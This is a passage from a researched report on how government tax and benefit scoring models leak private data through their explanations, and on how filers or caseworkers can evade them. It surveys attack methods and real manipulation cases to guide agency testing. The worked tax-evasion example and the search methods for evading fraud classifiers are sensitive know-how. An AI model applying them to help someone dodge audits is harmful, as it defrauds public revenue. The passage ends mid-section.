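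The survey also distinguishes between the person who requests an explanation, the person whose record it explains and the attacker. A claimant who reads how each factor contributed to her own score learns how the model scored her but very little about anyone else. Explanations that use past cases or counterfactuals from real records are exceptions, because even a single letter can reveal information about another person.

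Someone who collects many explanations can learn much more. In one study in the survey, an attacker used 1,000 queries to build a copy of an income model that agreed with the original about 93 percent of the time. In another study, the attacker recovered decision trees and random forests exactly. Counterfactuals help because the nearest case with a different decision often lies right beside a cut-off. An attacker with a good copy can try out different values for hidden attributes on her own computer. But these attackers chose their own queries, while a charity or tax preparer that gathers clients' letters has to work with whatever cases come in.

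A collector may also be able to infer whether a claimant's record was in the model's training data. The distance between the claimant's record and its counterfactual can be a clue, because models tend to behave differently on records they were trained on. On one set of home-loan data, this attack identified 5.13 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, about five times as many as random guessing would. In several tests on the Adult data and on diabetes data, it did little better than chance. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) shows that membership attacks can succeed using only a set of counterfactuals, without access to the model. An archive of old explanation letters could therefore be a risk even after the agency has shut the model down.

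The most direct threat comes from someone who obtains another person's explanation. In a linear model, each input's contribution to the score equals its weight multiplied by the gap between the person's value and the average. If every €1,000 of debt adds 0.02 to the score and the average debt is €3,000, a contribution of 0.10 means the person owes €8,000. One study in the survey proved that inputs to a linear regression can be recovered exactly from exact Shapley values.

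More complex models have no such simple formula, but an attacker can train a model to infer a person's data from the explanation. The survey describes a study that did this with explanations from Google, Microsoft and IBM services. The attack was tested on random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks, and neural networks were generally more vulnerable. As with the analyst's attack on an exact score, the target doesn't have to be in the training data. A caseworker who can open the explanation but not the full file may learn much of what the file contains, so the agency should restrict access to both in the same way. It also helps to delete old explanations once the time for an appeal has passed.

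### What protection takes from a claimant

To contest a decision, a claimant needs to know whether the agency's data about her is correct and which parts of it raised her score. If the agency recorded that she moved 40 days ago when she actually moved 400 days ago, most ways of making an explanation safer would also make this mistake harder to find.

An agency can add random noise to each contribution. Allana and colleagues tested this defense and two changes to training against Duddu and Boutet's attack. Synthetic training data made the attack less successful in 48 percent of tests, and training with differential privacy (which limits the influence of any one record) did so in 44 percent. In most of the other tests, the attack became more successful. Neither change was likely to help much, since both protect the people in the training data, while the attack targets the person receiving the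 explanation. Noise made the attack less successful in 119 of 128 tests, by up to 49 percent. The paper reports that noise worked in 93 percent of all 352 tests, but that figure fits only the 128 tests with noise.

The noisy explanations remained mostly faithful to the model by the paper's measures, but those measures are averages and don't show whether a particular claimant still sees the right main reason for their score. Noise that hides the contribution of sex from an attacker also hides it from a woman who suspects that the model counted her sex against her. The agency should generate the noise once for each case and reuse it, because an attacker who gets several noisy versions can average out the noise.

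Limits on repeated queries barely affect most claimants, who need only one explanation. They do hinder a claimant who wants to see whether correcting her address would change the result, or an adviser who helps dozens of clients. The limits also give only partial protection. Oksuz and colleagues note that an attacker can spread requests across many identities and that some attacks need so few queries that they look like normal use. Limits also don't protect an explanation that someone has already stolen.

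Synthetic counterfactuals avoid showing a claimant a real person's record. But the software may construct an impossible case, such as a parent with no children, or tell her to change something she can't. The agency should check each counterfactual against the rules for valid records and run it through the model to confirm that the decision changes. Like other synthetic records, counterfactuals can also reveal whether someone's record was in the training data, so the agency should test a large batch for this leak before sending any out.

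Broad categories, such as "housing history" or "contact with the welfare office", hide exact contributions and so reveal much less to an attacker. They may also be easier to read. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reports that end users find lists of contributions difficult to understand. But a claimant who sees only "housing history" can't tell that the agency has the wrong moving date. The agency can largely fix this by sending her the data it holds about her in that category. Her own moving date reveals nothing about other claimants, although the agency must make sure the letter reaches the right person. She still won't know how much the error raised her score, so she needs a reviewer inside the agency who can correct the date and run the model again.

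## Testing a classifier with manipulated returns and claims

The search that produces a counterfactual explanation can also help someone evade the model, if they file the record it finds. A tester can use a similar search to find out how many flagged returns or claims could escape detection. The result is meaningful only if she limits the search to changes that a real person could make and would gain from.

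Take a fictional tax model that scores each return like this:

score = −3 + 0.05 × deductions (% of income) + 1.5 × employer mismatch

The mismatch input is 1 if the income on the return differs from what the employer reported, and 0 otherwise. The score is in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50 percent chance that the return is wrong, and the agency flags every return above 0. A taxpayer with an income of €50,000 claims €20,000 in deductions, or 40 percent of his income, and has a mismatch. His score is −3 + 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, which means a chance of about 62 percent that his return is wrong, so the agency flags him.

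If he claims just under 30 percent, his score falls below 0 and he escapes detection. He gives up about €5,000 in deductions and, at a 30 percent tax rate, pays about €1,500 more in tax.

A tester who wants to know how many returns could escape this way, and at what price, can work through five steps.

### Step one: sort the fields by who controls them

A mutable field is one that the person being scored can change, such as the deductions on a return. A third-party field comes from someone else, such as an employer or a bank. A fixed field is one that nobody can change, such as a date of birth or the result of an earlier audit.

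The share of inputs that an attacker can change varies a lot between systems. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) treats 28 of the 33 inputs to a home-loan model as changeable. In its test of a model of online payments, the attacker can change only the type of card, the email domain and the device. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) gives the amount a customer has borrowed in the past as an example of a field the customer can't edit, because the lender's system fills it in.

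A tester can easily put inputs that the agency calculates from other fields in the wrong group. The employer mismatch compares the amount the employer reported with the amount the taxpayer reported, so the taxpayer can change it even though it looks like a third-party field. If the employer reported €52,000, the taxpayer can remove the mismatch by reporting €52,000 too. The tester should therefore sort the entries on the original form and then trace which model inputs each entry affects.

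Which fields an attacker can change depends on who the attacker is. A caseworker can edit the case notes but a claimant can't, so each kind of attacker needs a separate list of fields. Some fields can change only in one direction, or only with time. A claimant who moved last month can't have lived at her address for two years, but she can wait before she files a new claim.

### Step two: write down the rules of a feasible record

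A feasible input is an altered case that still obeys the rules a real record must obey. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use four kinds of rule:

- **Immutability:** the attacker can't change certain fields.
- **Boundaries:** a value must lie within a range, so a number of children can't be negative.
- **Type:** a field may accept only whole numbers, or only one option from a list.
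- **Relationships:** some fields must agree with others.

Relationships cause the most trouble. Many of these studies use data from Lending Club, a US online lender, in which the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T determine the monthly instalment I:

I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1 percent a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the loan to $9,000 without changing the instalment, the figures no longer agree and a simple check would reject the record. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) lists 94 boundaries, 19 immutable fields and 10 relationships for this dataset.

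Software can look for rules in past records when nobody has written them down. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses a database tool that searches for combinations of values that almost never occur together. The tool allows exceptions in up to 1 percent of the data, so that one badly typed record doesn't eliminate a useful rule. With this tolerance, however, a rare but genuine household in a welfare office's records may break a rule that holds for nearly everyone else, and a tester who relies on such rules could throw out feasible records.

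Ben-Tov and colleagues check a set of rules in two ways, both of which work for handwritten rules. First, they run unaltered real records through the rules, and most should pass. Then they take records that pass, break a relationship known to be true, and count how many of the broken records the rules catch. Rules that catch few of them will make an attack look more realistic than it is.

A manipulated record can obey every rule and still be impossible to file because the claimant lacks the evidence to support it. If the agency asks for a tenancy agreement, a claimant who changes the rent she reports needs an agreement that shows the same figure. The tester should list the evidence each change would require and take it into account when estimating how hard the change is to make.

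### Step three: set the attacker's cost and gain

Much of the research on adversarial inputs concerns images. There, the attacker alters a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, and the tester limits the size of the change:

find the x′ that maximises the model's error, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original, x′ is the altered version, the double bars denote the distance between them, and ε is the limit on that distance. This makes sense for an image because every input is a pixel's colour, measured in the same units.

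Kireev and colleagues argue that judging an attack by how small or imperceptible its changes are makes little sense for rows of data. Their example is a fraud detector that sees the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. Nobody can say whether a change from $200 to $201 is "imperceptible", and there is no natural way to measure the distance between an Android phone and an iPhone. The fraudster may not care about either, because a change from $200 to $2,000 is easy to see but worth much more if it gets past the detector.

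They replace distance with money. The cost of an altered record is the sum of the costs of changing each field, and these costs don't have to be symmetrical, so raising a figure can cost more than lowering it. The attacker's profit, which they call utility, is:

utility = gain − cost

The attacker files the altered record only if the utility reaches some minimum, which may be zero.

A measured success rate can be far too high if it ignores the attacker's costs. In one test, the attacker tried to disguise automated Twitter accounts by buying older accounts, likes and retweets. With no spending limit, the attack succeeded for 87 percent of accounts, averaged over three models. When each attack had to at least break even, it succeeded for about 22 percent. In the test on online payments, the same condition lowered the success rate only from 68 to 56 percent. These figures depend on the researchers'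 own estimates of prices and gains.

Suppose the fictional taxpayer's mismatch is his employer's mistake and only €10,000 of his deductions are genuine. He has underpaid by €3,000, and an audit would make him repay that plus a penalty of €1,500. If the agency audits every flagged return, avoiding a flag saves him €4,500 and costs him €1,500, so his utility is €3,000. If the agency audits half of the flagged returns, his expected saving is €2,250 and his utility is €750. If it audits a fifth, his expected saving is €900, which is less than the cost, so he does better to leave the false deductions in place and risk an audit.

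An agency will rarely know an attacker's costs exactly. Kireev and colleagues point out that a low estimate is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. By the same logic, the tester should use a high estimate of the attacker's gain.

The size of a change still matters where a person looks at the record. Cartella and colleagues gave extra weight to changes in fields that human investigators usually check, which steered their attack towards fields they rarely check. A tester can treat this extra weight as a higher risk of detection and subtract it from the gain. It is unclear how well any such measure predicts what an official would notice. Simonetto and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had compared the proposed measures with the judgments of real people.

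### Step four: search for altered records

The fictional model has only two inputs, so a tester can find the cut-off by hand. For a real model, the tester needs a search program, and the right program depends on whether the model has useful gradients.

**CAPGD**, the method from the 2024 paper, is for neural networks. It starts from the real record and repeatedly moves the mutable fields in the direction that most increases the model's error. Each broken rule counts against the result:

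value to maximise = model's error − sum of penalties for broken rules

Under a rule that open accounts can't outnumber total accounts, a record with 12 open accounts and 10 in total has a penalty of 2. After each move, the program repairs the record by recalculating any field that follows exactly from others, such as the loan instalment. It begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. It also makes a second attempt from a random nearby point, in case the first gets stuck among impossible records.

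On the Lending Club data, CAPGD reduced one network's accuracy on loans it should reject from 68.3 to 0.2 percent, while an earlier version of the attack had no effect. But on a dataset of internet traffic with 360 relationships between fields, CAPGD had no effect on any of the five networks.

**MOEVA**, from the 2021 paper, starts with many copies of the real record. In each round, it mixes and randomly changes their mutable fields, then keeps the copies that best combine a low score from the model, a small distance from the original, and few broken rules. MOEVA is slower than CAPGD, but it needs only the model's scores. On the internet traffic, where CAPGD had failed, it reduced one neural network's accuracy from 96.1 percent to zero.

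The 2024 paper recommends running CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the records where CAPGD fails. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies this combination to a newer type of model. It also includes a useful control, an "attack" that leaves every record unchanged, so any errors in the control are the model's ordinary mistakes.

A model that withstands a short search may fail a longer one. One network still classified 94 percent of the attacked traffic records correctly after 100 rounds of MOEVA's search, but none after 1,000. The tester should extend the search until the number of successful attacks stops rising.

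**CaFA** looks for rules in the data, alters the record and then repairs it. When altering the record, it scales each step to the field's range, rounds values in whole-number fields and picks exactly one option for each field that has a list of options. It can also freeze the least useful field after each attempt, so that the final record differs from the original in only a few fields. A constraint solver, like the one used to reconstruct training records from a forest, then adjusts as few fields as possible until the record obeys the rules. CaFA's published tests cover only neural networks.

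#### Why decision trees need black-box tests

Decision trees, like those in Rotterdam's model, have no useful gradients, so a gradient-based attack cannot work out which changes to a return or claim would alter its score. The software may still run and report that no attack succeeded. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) treats such results as uninformative, and an agency should do the same when a supplier offers them as proof of safety.

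A black-box search such as MOEVA avoids this problem. MOEVA found feasible ways to evade random forests for 42 percent of the Lending Club records, 32 percent of the phishing addresses and 5 percent of the internet traffic. Against a neural network, it succeeded on 97 percent of the Lending Club records.

Kireev and colleagues use a simpler method that takes costs into account. From the current record, the program tries every allowed change to a single field and chooses the one that lowers the score most for each euro spent. It repeats this until the record escapes or the money runs out. For the fictional taxpayer, the first round looks like this if the employer reported €52,000:

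| Change | Cost | New score | Fall in score per €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut deductions from €20,000 to €15,000 | €1,500 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Raise reported income to €52,000 | €600 | −1.08 | 2.63 |

The program would choose the second change, which brings the return's score well below the cut-off and costs less than half as much as the first. The score falls by slightly more than 1.5 because the same deductions are now a smaller share of income.

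A search that always takes the best next step can miss a cheaper attack. In the published tests, the attacks cost 1.8 times the true minimum on average. At least half cost the minimum, but a few cost over 100 times as much. The search could also stall on a tree model when two changes lower the score together but neither does so alone. Kireev and colleagues avoided fields that depend on each other. Real returns contain such fields, so a tester using one has to add the rules from step two and reject any change that breaks them.

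A tester who has the model file can search more exactly. She can read a tree model's cut-offs from the file and try only the cheapest value between each neighbouring pair. A search that tries only round numbers might miss the value that works.

#### Use the cut-off and access that apply in practice

Attack software is often designed for models that flag a case when its score reaches 0.5. Fraud is rare, so agencies and companies usually set a much lower cut-off. Cartella and colleagues found that standard tools did poorly because they stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5, even though the real system would still have flagged the payment.

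If the agency ranks cases instead, the cut-off is the score of the last case it has time to examine. One evader hardly changes that cut-off, but a large tax preparer who alters thousands of returns does, so the tester should also alter many returns at once and rank all the cases again.

These searches may run the model thousands of times for a single record. A tester inside the agency can do that, but an outsider would have to build a substitute model, attack it, and hope that the altered records also fool the real one. When Cartella and colleagues tried this with access to the training data, they were able to alter every fraudulent payment so that their own model missed it. Against a working commercial system, 13.6 percent of the attacks succeeded. The tester should report the success rate for both kinds of attacker, because the difference shows how much the agency gains by keeping the model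 private.

She should also run all of these tests on a copy of the system, because altered records that get into the live system could end up in the training data for the next model.

The main methods compare as follows. Square Attack and HopSkipJump are general black-box attacks that researchers first developed for images.

| Method | What it needs | Works on decision trees | How it handles the rules |
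|---|---|---|---|
| CAPGD | Gradients | No | Penalties and repairs during the search |
| MOEVA | Scores | Yes | Penalties during the search |
| CaFA | Gradients | No | Repairs after altering the record |
| Search by Kireev and colleagues | Scores and costs | Yes | Allowed values only; the tester adds relationships |
| Square Attack | Scores | Yes | None |
| HopSkipJump | Decisions only | Yes | None |

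### Step five: count the escapes that are feasible

Discarding or repairing rule-breaking records after an attack can make a classifier look safer than it is. In the 2021 tests on internet traffic, a standard gradient attack fooled a neural network with every record, but none of the altered records were feasible. After the researchers repaired them with a solver, all the records obeyed the rules, but none fooled the network. MOEVA, which considered the rules during its search, found a feasible alteration of every record that fooled the network.

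Zeng and colleagues made this comparison the subject of FraudBench, a benchmark for fraud and credit models. It uses four public datasets:

- 284,807 card payments with anonymised fields
- 590,540 online payments, known as IEEE-CIS
- about 1.3 million simulated card payments, known as Sparkov
- about 1.3 million loans from Lending Club

They draw a tenth of each dataset, train on most of that and attack a fifth of it.

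The benchmark has three protocols. Protocol A runs the attack without enforcing the rules. Protocol B runs the same attack and discards infeasible records afterwards. Protocol C builds the rules into the attack by repairing the record after every step. It has two versions, one in which the attacker can change any field and one in which she can change only the fields a real attacker would control.

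The table shows how many predictions CAPGD changed with a feasible record. The target was a neural network with no defences, and each figure is an average over three runs.

| Dataset | Filtered afterwards | Rules built in, any field | Rules built in, mutable fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The anonymised card data isn't in the table because nobody can write meaningful rules for fields without names.

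On the Lending Club data, an agency that filtered afterwards would have reported about four successes in a test set of roughly 26,800 loans, when the same attack could produce more than 2,800. The usual performance measure would have been just as misleading. Zeng and colleagues measure how well the model ranks the rare bad cases on a scale where 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.308 on untouched loans and 0.306 after filtering, but only 0.105 with the rules built in.

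On Lending Club, the attacker did better when she could change fewer fields. She changed about 2,830 predictions in both versions, but they were all feasible only in the restricted one. This is probably because an attacker who can't change the credit-bureau fields also can't break the rules that connect them.

On the online payments, the restriction removed nearly all the successes. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that borrowers fill in many of the fields the loan model relies on, while the payment model relies mostly on fields a customer can't change.

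The protocol can change which model looks best. When Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack on the online payments, the neural network held up best under Protocol A and a boosted-tree model came last, but Protocol B reversed the order. An agency choosing between two suppliers could therefore pick a different one depending on which protocol it used.

The benchmark counts changed predictions in either direction, so the 2,832.3 may include reliable borrowers whom the altered record made look risky, which no attacker would want. Each number could change by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, regardless of how much money the change would cost. As the paper describes the method, that limit is also too small to switch a record from one category to another, so the tests provide little evidence about someone who changes their household type. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their limit doesn't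 model an attacker's costs and that three runs may be too few for the rarest kinds of fraud.

An agency's own count should start with the returns and claims that the model flagged and that turned out to be incorrect. The tester then reports how many of them the filer could feasibly have altered to avoid the flag, how many of those alterations would have been profitable, and what they typically cost. She should also break the results down by type of income. Self-employed people report more figures that nobody else confirms than employees do, so a model that looks robust on average may be easy for them to evade. If they do evade it, the agency's attention shifts to employees.

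### What carries over to tax and benefits

All these tests use loans, card payments, websites and other non-government data. None of them was run on a tax or benefits system, so the rates don't apply to those systems.

The lesson about filtering also applies to tax returns, because it concerns the method and not the data. An attack that ignores the rules of a tax return will mostly produce impossible returns, so counting the few possible ones measures how poor the attack was. *CaFA* also supports this lesson. Earlier researchers had concluded that rules between fields make a model harder to attack, because their attacks succeeded at most 60 percent of the time once they applied the rules. The attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues succeeded 87.6 percent of the time with the same type of rule.

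The contrast between the loans and the online payments probably applies to government systems too. Self-reported deductions resemble the loan application, while wages that an employer also reports are more like the payment fields that customers can't change. Because Rotterdam's inputs came from the city's own files, a claimant might have been able to change few of them. This is only a guess until someone repeats the test on such a model, with a list of the fields that claimants can change.

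The biggest gap is that the 2,832.3 figure comes from a neural network, while governments often use decision trees. FraudBench also attacks boosted trees, but only under Protocols A and B. On the Lending Club data, Square Attack changed far fewer predictions on the boosted trees than on the neural network (290.3 against 2,797.3). Trees might be safer, or this might be another case of an attack that wasn't designed for the rules. An agency with a boosted-tree model would have to run the missing test itself, using a search like MOEVA's.

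### Evasion or better compliance?

In image research, an altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so a model that changes its answer is wrong. A tax return is different because the alteration can make it true. When the fictional taxpayer cuts his deductions to escape a flag, whether he has cheated the agency or obeyed the law depends on what he was entitled to claim. If his income really is €50,000, the possibilities include these:

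| Genuine deductions | Effect of cutting the claim from €20,000 to €15,000 | Tax still missing |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | He overclaims by €5,000 instead of €10,000 | €1,500 |
| €15,000 | A false return becomes a correct one | None |
| €20,000 | An honest taxpayer gives up money to avoid an audit | None; he overpays by €1,500 |

All three count as successful attacks under the definition Kireev and colleagues use. They deliberately don't require the altered record to remain fraudulent, because they consider any feasible record that achieves the attacker's goal a threat. That suits payment fraud, where the thief still has the stolen card after changing the device. But a tax authority would welcome the second case, and might have introduced the model partly to encourage it.

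In the first case, the treasury receives €1,500 more than if he had filed the original return and nobody had audited it, but €1,500 less than he owes, and it loses the chance to discover the shortfall. The treasury does worse if he instead raises his reported income to €52,000 to match the employer's mistake. He then pays only €600 more, keeps all €10,000 of false deductions and still owes €2,400. The data the model receives now look like those of someone who has corrected his return.

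The tester can separate these cases only if she knows the correct tax for each return, which random audits provide. For every altered return that the model fails to flag, she compares the tax on it with the correct tax, then adds up the shortfalls. She should also run the search on honest returns that the model flagged. If many of those taxpayers could avoid an audit by giving up a deduction they are entitled to, the model pressures people to overpay, and a count of successful evasions would not reveal this.

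## Manipulation of government scores in practice

People who manipulate a score without a search program have to know the rule or guess it. The best evidence on what they then do comes from Colombia, Ecuador and Kenya. Colombia's score was a weighted sum used to decide who got benefits, Ecuador's tax authority compared two figures for the same company, and the Kenyan model existed only for an experiment. None of this evidence concerns a machine-learning model that a government uses to choose whom to investigate.

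### Falsified answers in Colombia

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households in poorer neighbourhoods and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. The score was a weighted sum of answers about housing, utilities, education, income and the members of the household. Urban families with 47 points or fewer qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, and the municipalities processed the answers.

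In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored just below the eligibility limit than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003.

Colombia's 1999 recession could have pushed more families below 47 but would not have clustered them right beside it. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody was trying to qualify for a benefit, and found no jump at 47.

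Much of the falsification seems to have happened in municipal offices rather than in people's homes. When the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the originals, so officials had rarely overwritten a final score and the false information must have been in the answers. Around 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of other families in the same municipality and month, and 97 percent of them scored below 47, compared with about half the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. They all had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and one person had entered the data.

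The likely motive was to win votes. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were close, but only in the six months before an election. The jump was also slightly smaller where more people read newspapers or there were more community organisations. Before the officials had the formula, many residents thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held more interviews at election time. The journal version, Camacho and Conover (2011), describes the timing of the interviews as strategic and the later manipulation as corrupt.

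By the researchers' rough estimate, three million people had their scores changed, which cost around 7 percent of the health and social security budget. The families' circumstances stayed the same, so this was false reporting. There were also stories of households hiding belongings or borrowing children for the interview, but the study doesn't measure how common this was.

The Colombian case is a reason for testers to take manipulation by caseworkers at least as seriously as manipulation by claimants. The officials had the formula, controlled the data and could change thousands of records at once. A similar check for a jump would work on any score with a known cut-off, if the tester has comparable data from people with nothing to gain. It wouldn't work well in a system like Rotterdam's, which ranked recipients instead of using a fixed cut-off, though searching for batches of near-identical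 records would still make sense.

Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret, but individuals still manipulated the system, according to a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that Camacho and Conover cite.

### Matching revenue with costs in Ecuador

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority emailed almost 8,000 companies whose reported revenue was lower than the amount it had calculated from other sources, such as customers' purchase records and credit-card sales. It asked them to correct their returns. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, compared the companies' returns before and after the emails. The returns covered years that had already ended, so a company could change what it reported but not the business it had done.

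Only 11 to 19 percent of companies filed an amended return, depending on the round of emails. In two of the three rounds, the email stated the revenue figure that the authority had calculated, and more than a third of the companies that amended their returns entered exactly that figure. Companies that raised their reported revenue in these rounds added an average of 93 cents for each dollar of the gap, compared with 36 cents in the round without a figure.

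The companies also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. For each dollar of the gap, taxable profit therefore rose by:

(1 − 0.96) × 0.93 = 0.037 dollars

At Ecuador's tax rate, that is less than one cent of extra tax. The companies most often added to "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority could hardly verify without a full audit.

Carrillo and colleagues doubt that honest forgetfulness about sales and the costs that went with them explains much. Of the companies that received an email, 28 percent had originally reported no revenue, and the profit rate on the added business was unrelated to the rate a company had reported before. The study had no random control group, but companies that received no email almost never amended their old returns.

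Like Ecuador's companies, the fictional taxpayer raised his reported income to match the figure from his employer. The companies also adjusted their reported costs, whereas he left his false deductions unchanged. Testers should check the tax due, because they would count these returns as corrected if they checked only whether the mismatch had disappeared.

The Ecuadorian study also offers some evidence of people guessing a rule. Tax officials told the researchers that they paid close attention to profit as a share of revenue when choosing which companies to audit, and many owners and accountants said they chose this ratio carefully. Suppose a company has $1,000,000 in revenue and $900,000 in costs, but wants to pay tax on only $50,000 of profit. It could invent $50,000 in costs, for a profit rate of 5 percent. If it instead reports $100,000 in revenue and $50,000 in costs, it pays the same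 tax but has a profit rate of 50 percent, which looks much less suspicious.

This would explain why some companies reported lower costs than their suppliers' records and customs records showed, even though higher costs reduce tax. About 26 percent of all returns understated costs in this way. Many of these came from companies that owed no tax and had little reason to list every cost, but 5 percent of the returns with tax due also left out costs.

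### Strategic classification and the Kenyan experiment

In strategic classification, an agency publishes a rule, and people go to some trouble or expense to change their behaviour in response. The agency expects this when it chooses the rule. Computer scientists have mostly studied the problem in theory. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, developed a way to train a model for this problem and tested it on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

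Their method starts with what a person would do if the rule paid them for a certain behaviour. Each extra unit earns the same amount, but gets harder to produce. The person stops when another unit would cost more than it earns:

extra units = g × β / c

β is what the rule pays per unit, c measures how quickly the cost rises, and g is the person's skill at manipulation. If the rule pays 2 shillings per text message and c is 0.1, someone with a skill of 1 sends 20 extra texts. They earn 40 shillings for an effort worth 20. Someone with a skill of 2.5 sends 50.

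If everyone sent 20 extra texts, the agency could subtract 20 from each count and its predictions would be as good as before, although people would have wasted their time. The predictions suffer when some people can manipulate more easily than others. The agency therefore looks for the weight β and starting value β₀ that minimise the average of:

[correct decision − β₀ − β × (usual behaviour + g × β / c)]²

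Ordinary regression leaves out the term g × β / c because it assumes that people will behave as before. With several inputs, the new method puts less weight on inputs that people can easily change, even if those inputs were the best predictors in the old data. A standard technique that simplifies models by dropping weaker predictors can instead remove the input that is hardest to manipulate.

To measure how hard each behaviour was to manipulate, Björkegren and colleagues had participants install an app that recorded how they used their phones, though not what they said or wrote. In some weeks, the app offered money for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text. Participants sent about 25 more texts a week for each cent offered per text. When the offer was for calling more people during working hours, each cent raised the number of people called by only about 0.5. Outgoing messages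 and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and averages were easier than measures of variation. The most skilled tenth of participants found manipulation at least 2.5 times as easy as the least skilled tenth.

In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly varied how much participants knew about the rule. Disclosing the rule made standard models' predictions 23 percent worse on average, compared with about 8 percent for models designed to account for manipulation. These figures come from the 2020 paper, which the researchers have since revised as *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

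Participants changed how they used their phones, but sending more texts didn't make them richer, so the impression their behaviour gave was false. On a benefit claim, where the claimant supplies the answers, lying may be easier than changing behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census made people under-report owning one by 16 percent in a follow-up survey.

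The experiment is good evidence that an agency can measure how hard a model's inputs are to manipulate and use that to build a more resistant model. It is weaker evidence of how much an agency would lose by publishing a fraud score. Phone use barely predicted income to begin with, as 12 behaviours together explained only 2.4 percent of the variation. The researchers also limited their rules to three behaviours so that participants could understand them, while a model like Rotterdam's uses hundreds of inputs.

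### Understanding a rule and searching for a gap

A program can craft an adversarial input without anyone understanding the rule. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes how a fraudster with many stolen bank cards could try different payments, accept that the bank will block some cards, and learn which payments get through. A search program could find a gap between two cut-offs in the 500 decision trees of Rotterdam's model that no claimant would notice, even if the city published every question in the model.

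People with a rough idea of the rule don't need to try thousands of cases to manipulate a score. Ecuador's accountants watched the profit rate because they believed that the auditors did. Such beliefs can be wrong, as when residents in Colombia thought an interview was enough, but enforcement can correct them. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Chile, where stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish helped vendors learn how the inspections worked and get around them.

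An agency therefore needs to test for both kinds of manipulation. The search methods described earlier cover the machine-crafted cases. For the rest, a tester could hold focus groups, as the researchers in the Kenyan study did to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour before they explained these to the participants. Accountants and benefits advisers could probably tell a tester within an afternoon which entries their clients would adjust and which adjustments an official could check.

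The formula for strategic classification also treats every change in behaviour as manipulation, so it doesn't cover changes that improve the outcome itself, such as a taxpayer dropping a false deduction. A tax agency that followed the formula and gave deductions less weight might remove a useful incentive to report them honestly.

### How manipulation reaches the next model

If a manipulated return escapes an audit, the agency never learns that it was false and trains its next model without that information. Economists call this the selective labels problem, in which an agency knows the outcome only for the cases someone chose to investigate. Italy's revenue agency audits about 2 percent of sole traders' returns, according to Battaglini and colleagues, so the rest have no label.

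The problem gets worse when auditors use information that isn't in the data. Suppose an auditor picks a restaurant because it is always full but reports little income. The data doesn't show that the restaurant is full, so the model learns that restaurants with similar tax returns cheat.

Battaglini and colleagues found a partial way around this. The Italian agency has five years to audit a return, so it later audits some returns that it passed over in an earlier year. The researchers replaced the 10 percent of audits that their model ranked least promising with the same number of these later audits, choosing the ones it ranked most promising. Detected evasion rose by 39 percent and the amount that taxpayers paid back rose by 29 percent. When the researchers instead assumed that the replacements would be no better than an average audit, detected evasion rose by only 6.5 percent.

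The method works only for returns that the agency eventually audited. Battaglini and colleagues argue that the agency is unlikely to postpone its most promising cases on purpose, and they found that returns audited late were much like the others. But the agency may never audit a successfully manipulated return, so while the results show that it could choose better among the kinds of evasion it already finds, they provide little evidence about the kinds it misses.

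Some agencies and researchers fill the gap by treating unaudited cases as honest, which can be worse than leaving them out. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 tax returns claim deductions just below the level that triggers an audit, and 400 of them are false because the filers have learned where the trigger is. If the agency trains its next model only on audited returns, the model has no examples from this range and has to extrapolate from others. Labeling all 2,000 returns as honest instead trains the model to treat deductions at this level as a sign of honesty, although one return in five is false.

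A 2018 study of firms in Delhi, which Battaglini and colleagues describe, had to use labels of this kind. It covered about 300,000 firms, of which 538 were known to be fraudulent. The researchers did not know which of the others had passed an audit and which had never been audited, so their model treated both groups as legitimate, including any firms whose fraud had gone undetected.

#### Why frequent retraining may not help

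Agencies often hope to keep up with manipulation by retraining the model. Björkegren and colleagues tested this in a simulation with three inputs, one of which predicted the outcome well but was easy to manipulate. The table shows each rule's average squared error when people ignore the rule and after they react to it.

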